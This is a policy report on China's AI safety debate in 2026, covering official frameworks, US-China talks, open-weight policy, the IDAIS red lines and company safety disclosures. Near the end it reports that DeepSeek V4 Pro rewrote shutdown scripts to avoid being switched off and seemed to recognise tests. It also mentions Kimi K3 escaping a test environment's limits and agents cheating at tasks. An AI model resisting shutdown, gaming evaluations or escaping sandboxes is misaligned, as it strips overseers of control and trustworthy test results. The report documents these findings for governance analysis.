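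The estimate of likelihood now looks too low. In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British government test environment, The Straits Times reported, and a month later TC260 described this general kind of misbehaviour as having already happened. Neither amounts to a catastrophe, but if CAICT applied its own criteria again, it would have good reason to rank loss of control higher.

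### Warnings from the leadership

Two members of the top leadership have raised AI's risks before foreign business audiences. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that disorderly competition over AI could become a "gray rhino", the usual Chinese term for a large, visible danger that people ignore until it strikes. Premier Li Qiang went further at the Forum's summer meeting in Dalian in June 2026, warning that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation*. He also mentioned disruption to jobs, security threats and ethical lapses.

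Ding's warning about rivalry between countries is also a complaint about American policy. Li's warning is better evidence of concern about the technology, since he blamed delay by governments. But his own government has not hurried to pass a general AI law. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of extremely dangerous AI, which would let officials act on warnings like Li's.

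The CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. They asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and asked that users keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

### September 2026: a call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing for a global slowdown in AI development. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China. But he also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

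The Chinese foreign ministry rejected the essay two days later. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). President Donald Trump, who said that "whoever wins AI, wins", also showed little enthusiasm for slowing down.

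In the same few days, Chen Yixin published his essay on six risks and the CAC released Framework 3.0. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports both the warnings and the refusal. The refusal does not establish that the Chinese government cares about safety only when safety does not slow development, because Amodei had offered a slowdown in which China would stay behind. Guo's answer shows that the government will not accept those terms, but not how it would respond to an offer that slowed both countries equally, which neither Amodei nor Washington was making.

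### What the talks have produced

During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which promised to end a two-year freeze, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

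Xi accepted it within the week, on a state visit to Washington. The two governments then published nearly identical texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss "risks and benefits related to SI", using Trump's preferred name for the technology. China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to AI". Both texts include a channel for incidents, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government made clear which incidents would justify using it. Chinese officials later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

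Bessent set out a fuller agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

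Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that the United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting.

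The clearest result is about weapons. On his return, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is much broader than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, since "involved" is weaker than the Lima statement's "control".

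These steps are worth having because an early warning could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But they wouldn't slow a laboratory in either country, and they require so little sacrifice that they can't show what the Chinese government would give up for safety.

### How to read the official concern

Analysts disagree about whether the concern will lead to more demanding action. Sheehan and Singer think it could, arguing that the Framework is written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, not for foreign readers. TC260 released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week and chose not to present it at the UN meetings a week later. It had turned version 1.0 into a draft list of technical standards within four months, and began recruiting drafters for a risk-grading standard ten days after version 2.0 came out. Even so, they judged in October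 2025 that China still gave more weight to the opportunities of development than to the risks.

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, asked in September 2026 whether China is having an AI safety debate, and saw a contest between control and speed. Some American analysts are harsher about China's motives. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expected no good-faith negotiation on AI safety and recommended narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said China had used earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States, and had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge of AI. She suggested judging the new dialogue by whether China sends technical experts.

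The revisions of the Framework support Sheehan and Singer's reading, since officials who wanted only a diplomatic gesture would not need nine pages on managing agents. Lee's description better fits the government's behaviour when safety and speed conflict, as they did in September. Both readings could be right if the leadership has not yet decided. One speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it.

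### What open-weight policy shows

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users may strip out the safeguards of open-weight models and that no developer can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily inspect their rules.

Officials have nevertheless allowed the releases. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. The next day in Shanghai, Xi urged his audience to encourage open source and warned about loss of control in the same speech, as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) observed. Graham Webster concluded in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that officials did not see the open distribution of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or GLM 5.2 as an unacceptable risk. The British finding about Kimi K3 came after its release,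 so it cannot have influenced the decision to allow it.

The benefits of open models are large and immediate. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, and developers have built more than 100,000 further models on Alibaba's Qwen. Open models also give China something to offer the members of WAICO. Chinese developers also argue that open models help safety because defenders can inspect them and adapt them for their own use. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion by AI agents in July, after more restricted American models were less useful.

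These are serious arguments for openness, but they apply less well to a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because defenders may need years to respond. The government requires a public chatbot to pass tests on political content before it opens in China, but it addresses dangerous capabilities in downloadable models mostly through advice. In practice, the government still ranks catastrophic misuse below political content and the spread of Chinese technology.

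That may be changing. The Jamestown Foundation sees signs of a tiered system, with different rules for different open models. China also had new export controls on AI by late October 2026, but AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, called them "not the end of open weight". The controls may protect know-how as much as safety.

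## What do Chinese scientists say about catastrophic risk, and what do companies do about it?

Several of China's most senior computer scientists rank loss of control and catastrophic misuse much higher than their government does. Since October 2023 they have joined foreign colleagues in five statements, asking for far more control over the most capable models than Chinese law requires. Chinese AI companies have made looser promises and have published little evidence of whether they keep them.

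### Who signs the IDAIS statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together a few dozen scientists and policy experts for several days at a time. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS.

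The Chinese signatories include university deans, a retired diplomat and company executives. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists these people among others:

| Signatory | Post | Statements signed, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of two Tsinghua computing schools; Turing Award winner | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
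| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of Baidu | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Fu Ying | Former vice-minister of foreign affairs | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zeng Yi | Director of an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
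| Zhang Hongjiang | Founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Zhang Peng | Head of Zhipu AI, now Z.AI | Beijing |
| Li Hang | Head of research at ByteDance | Beijing |
| Wei Kai | Director of CAICT's AI institute | Shanghai |

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed again in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The groups of signatories are small. In Beijing, *AI Safety in China #13* counted 24, of whom 13 worked in China. A personal signature also doesn't bind an employer, and Zhang Peng's company has since released some of China's strongest open-weight models.

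### Oxford, 2023

The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October, but it has little in common with the scientists' statement and does not mention catastrophe. In the Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023), the scientists saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether" and thought AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They added that even AI that does what its makers intend could destabilize existing institutions.

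They asked governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and the models that others build from them. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, require independent audits, and be able to shut down a dangerous system and all its copies. The shutdown demand is very hard to reconcile with China's open-weight releases.

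The most specific demand was that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety, and that governments fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. The scientists repeated the figure in Beijing five months later. In Venice they asked only for international funds that would grow to a "significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research.

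### The five red lines of Beijing

In March 2024 the second group drew up a list of things that no AI system should do, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out under five headings:

1. Autonomous replication or improvement. No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The line also covers building a new system of similar or greater ability. People can't reliably switch off a system that has copied itself to computers they don't know about.
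2. Power seeking. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The scientists did not define "unduly", so it is unclear whether an agent that rents extra computing power to finish a task has crossed the line.
3. Assisting weapon development. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The danger here is a human with a capable tool, so a perfectly obedient model could cross this line.
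4. Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out attacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A model that only helps a human hacker stays within this line, however good its help.
5. Deception. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines. This line protects the rest, since a test is worth little if the model can hide what it is able to do.

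The scientists wanted reliable tests for each line before any system came close to crossing it, and they put the burden of proof on developers. To enforce the lines, they proposed that countries register large models and training runs, and that access to global markets depend on whether a country's rules pass an international audit. A country with weak rules would lose customers abroad. Chinese diplomats usually object to such trade barriers, although this one would apply to every country equally.

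### Venice, Shanghai and London

The scientists turned to institutions at their Venice meeting in September 2024 and made three proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

The first was a set of emergency agreements, under which national safety authorities would register models, report incidents, and agree in advance on "tripwires" and how to respond when a model sets one off. An international body would coordinate the authorities.

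The second was a safety assurance framework. Developers would test their models against early-warning thresholds set somewhat below the red lines. A model under the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", as engineers do in other dangerous industries. This is a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and monitoring would continue after release.

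The third was research into verification, so that countries that distrust each other can check claims about AI without seeing each other's secrets. The scientists suggested audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. This is the most useful of the three for relations between China and the United States, because neither government is likely to accept limits if it can't tell whether the other is cheating.

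The signatories of a statement in Shanghai in July 2025 focused on deception. They wrote that some existing systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control, and they asked for safety assurance, verifiable red lines and systems designed to be safe from the start. CAICT's Wei Kai and a colleague signed. Four months later, CAICT gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority. These positions are compatible, since a person can think that deceptive behaviour is real but catastrophe is still some way off.

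The London group of April 2026 concentrated on misuse. In the text published in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the scientists predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse was "not far behind". They asked for testing before release and for delays where the results warrant them, backed by a legal compact because they thought voluntary promises would not be enough. They argued that delay matters most for open-weight models. Moonshot AI published the weights of one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The scientists also asked developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of training data, and governments to require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders.

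### Do officials listen?

The organisers say the Beijing participants presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* adds that Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, was among the company heads at that meeting. Hosts usually express enthusiasm out of politeness, so this is weak evidence of influence.

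The scientists' official roles are stronger evidence. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that self-improving AI could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai dialogue and now chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, with Wei Kai as one of his deputies. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks, as *AI Safety in China #26* reports. Having people like these on the committee helps explain the Framework's growing attention to loss of control. But the compulsory parts of their programme, such as safety cases and delayed releases, have not become Chinese law.

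China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, began work in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, and expected tension between that role and the leadership's more immediate interest in growth. The American institute had by then dropped "safety" from its name.

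### What Concordia AI counts

Concordia AI has tried to measure how much safety work Chinese researchers do. It published its first "State of AI Safety in China" report in October 2023 and further editions in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It counts Chinese groups' technical papers on frontier safety, including topics such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge, testing models for power-seeking, and preventing misuse in biology and chemistry. It also identifies the "key" groups that write many of these papers.

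The spring 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), found nearly 15 such papers a month over the previous half year, and 11 key groups. The July 2026 edition found about 36 papers for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). There were now 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had contributed to roughly one paper in ten. The apparent fourfold increase in papers is approximate, because the 2024 figure is an average and the later ones are for single months, which a conference deadline can push up.

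The increase is probably real, but safety's share of Chinese AI research may not have grown, because researchers may also be writing more papers on everything else in AI. The count of fifty-seven papers doesn't measure how important their results are, and a paper on preventing deception protects nobody until a company uses it. The counts also don't measure funding. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", with little philanthropy and few full-time jobs. Foreign non-profits can't easily fill the gap, because they must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner. The scientists' demand for a third of research budgets is far from being met.

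Concordia AI has an interest in these numbers because it promotes AI safety and wants foreigners to cooperate with China on it, so it benefits from evidence that China has plenty of safety researchers. Its founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement, and *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation went to San Francisco in October 2026 to brief OpenAI's staff. This interest is no reason to distrust Concordia's arithmetic, but Concordia also decides which papers count as frontier safety.

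Its other measuring project, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, tests models from leading developers in several countries. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes the first version, from 2025, which covered 15 developers and four dangers: cyberattack, biological misuse, chemical misuse and loss of control. In May 2026 the testers found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter. In August they reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. They had launched a second version of the platform in July, so part of the increase may reflect the new version rather than a change in the models.

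### The case against the alarm

Many people in China do not share these scientists' fears. Lily Kuo reported in The New York Times that doomsday warnings seem remote and distinctly Western to many Chinese (also published in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, 2026). One reason is confidence that if an AI system went rogue, the state could cut the power, shut down the internet and arrest whoever was responsible.

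This argument has some merit. The Chinese government can close a service or disconnect a region faster than most governments can, and the Oxford scientists asked governments to improve their ability to shut systems down in an emergency. But the argument assumes that officials would notice the problem in time and control the machines the system runs on. They might not notice in time if the system conceals what it is doing, and they don't control a server abroad running a downloaded model.

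A second group accepts that the danger is possible but would deal with other things first. CAICT's ranking is the most careful version of this view. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke described officials with similar priorities, who worry that people will use AI to tear society apart before any machine does. Others put development first, like the writers in state media who argued against a general AI law for now. These are reasonable positions for a country with many urgent uses for AI and a limited number of regulators. They would be stronger if work on fraud, jobs or bias took resources away from work on catastrophic risk, but so little money goes to catastrophic risk that there is not much to divert.

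Suspicion of American motives also plays a part. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that Chinese state media described Amodei's September call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook". That objection concerns the terms of a slowdown, not whether advanced AI is dangerous. Kuo's report also mentions a cultural explanation, that Chinese tradition treats AI as part of nature rather than as a destroyer. This seems the weakest reason, because Yao, Xue and Zeng share that culture and still signed the red lines.

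Yao's own view is less gloomy than the statements might suggest. In Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he worries that people may struggle to control AI smarter than themselves, but he also believes everyone can live better if governments manage safety well.

It is hard to tell how many Chinese researchers take each side. A few dozen signatures, press reports about the national mood and collections of friendly quotations aren't enough to establish the numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, compiled one such collection, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), to show that China wants to coordinate, and by design the collection leaves out people who disagree.

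### What companies promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments under an industry alliance linked to CAICT. They promised, among other things, to test their models for serious dangers and to be more open about what the models can do. The commitments include no penalty for violations and no numerical thresholds comparable to the pass marks for chatbot content.

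Chinese companies have disclosed little about safety since then. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters. The results were available at or before launch for only nine models. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

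These figures do not directly measure whether companies kept their commitments. The count starts almost four years before the commitments were made, and the 857 releases presumably include many small or specialised models that pose little danger. Counting only the most capable models released since December 2024 would be a fairer test and might show better results.

The same article acknowledges that companies may also have tested their models without publishing the results. This is plausible in China, where companies already send the CAC their chatbot tests, but those tests are about content. If a company has privately tested whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, a hospital or foreign developer that downloads the model can't use the result to decide what safeguards to add. The Beijing signatories asked developers to demonstrate safety convincingly, and developers can't do that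 in private unless a regulator examines the evidence.

Chinese companies' safety practices show signs of improvement. In its September and October 2026 newsletters, Concordia AI noted a new safety department at ByteDance, restrictions on cyberattacks in Moonshot's Kimi, and work at DeepSeek on agents that cheat at their tasks. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, which is closer to what the London group had asked for. In December, *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argued that Chinese companies were finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

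The most detailed evidence comes from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned and paid for. It found the model less dangerous than the strongest open and closed models in all five areas examined. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself, so it did not cross the Beijing line on cyberattacks. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

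The results on control were more worrying. In tests without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off, and with guardrails it still did so in 12%. The testers advised caution about this result because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and a model that can tell may behave better or worse elsewhere. Persistent attempts to get around its safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

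DeepSeek could not edit or veto the findings, and it agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on them. An evaluator that hopes for more customers still has some reason to be lenient, although the shutdown result suggests that Concordia AI was not especially so. Timing is the larger problem. If the "0813" in the model's name refers to 13 August, the assessment came out more than three months after the model, too late for anyone to act on it before release.
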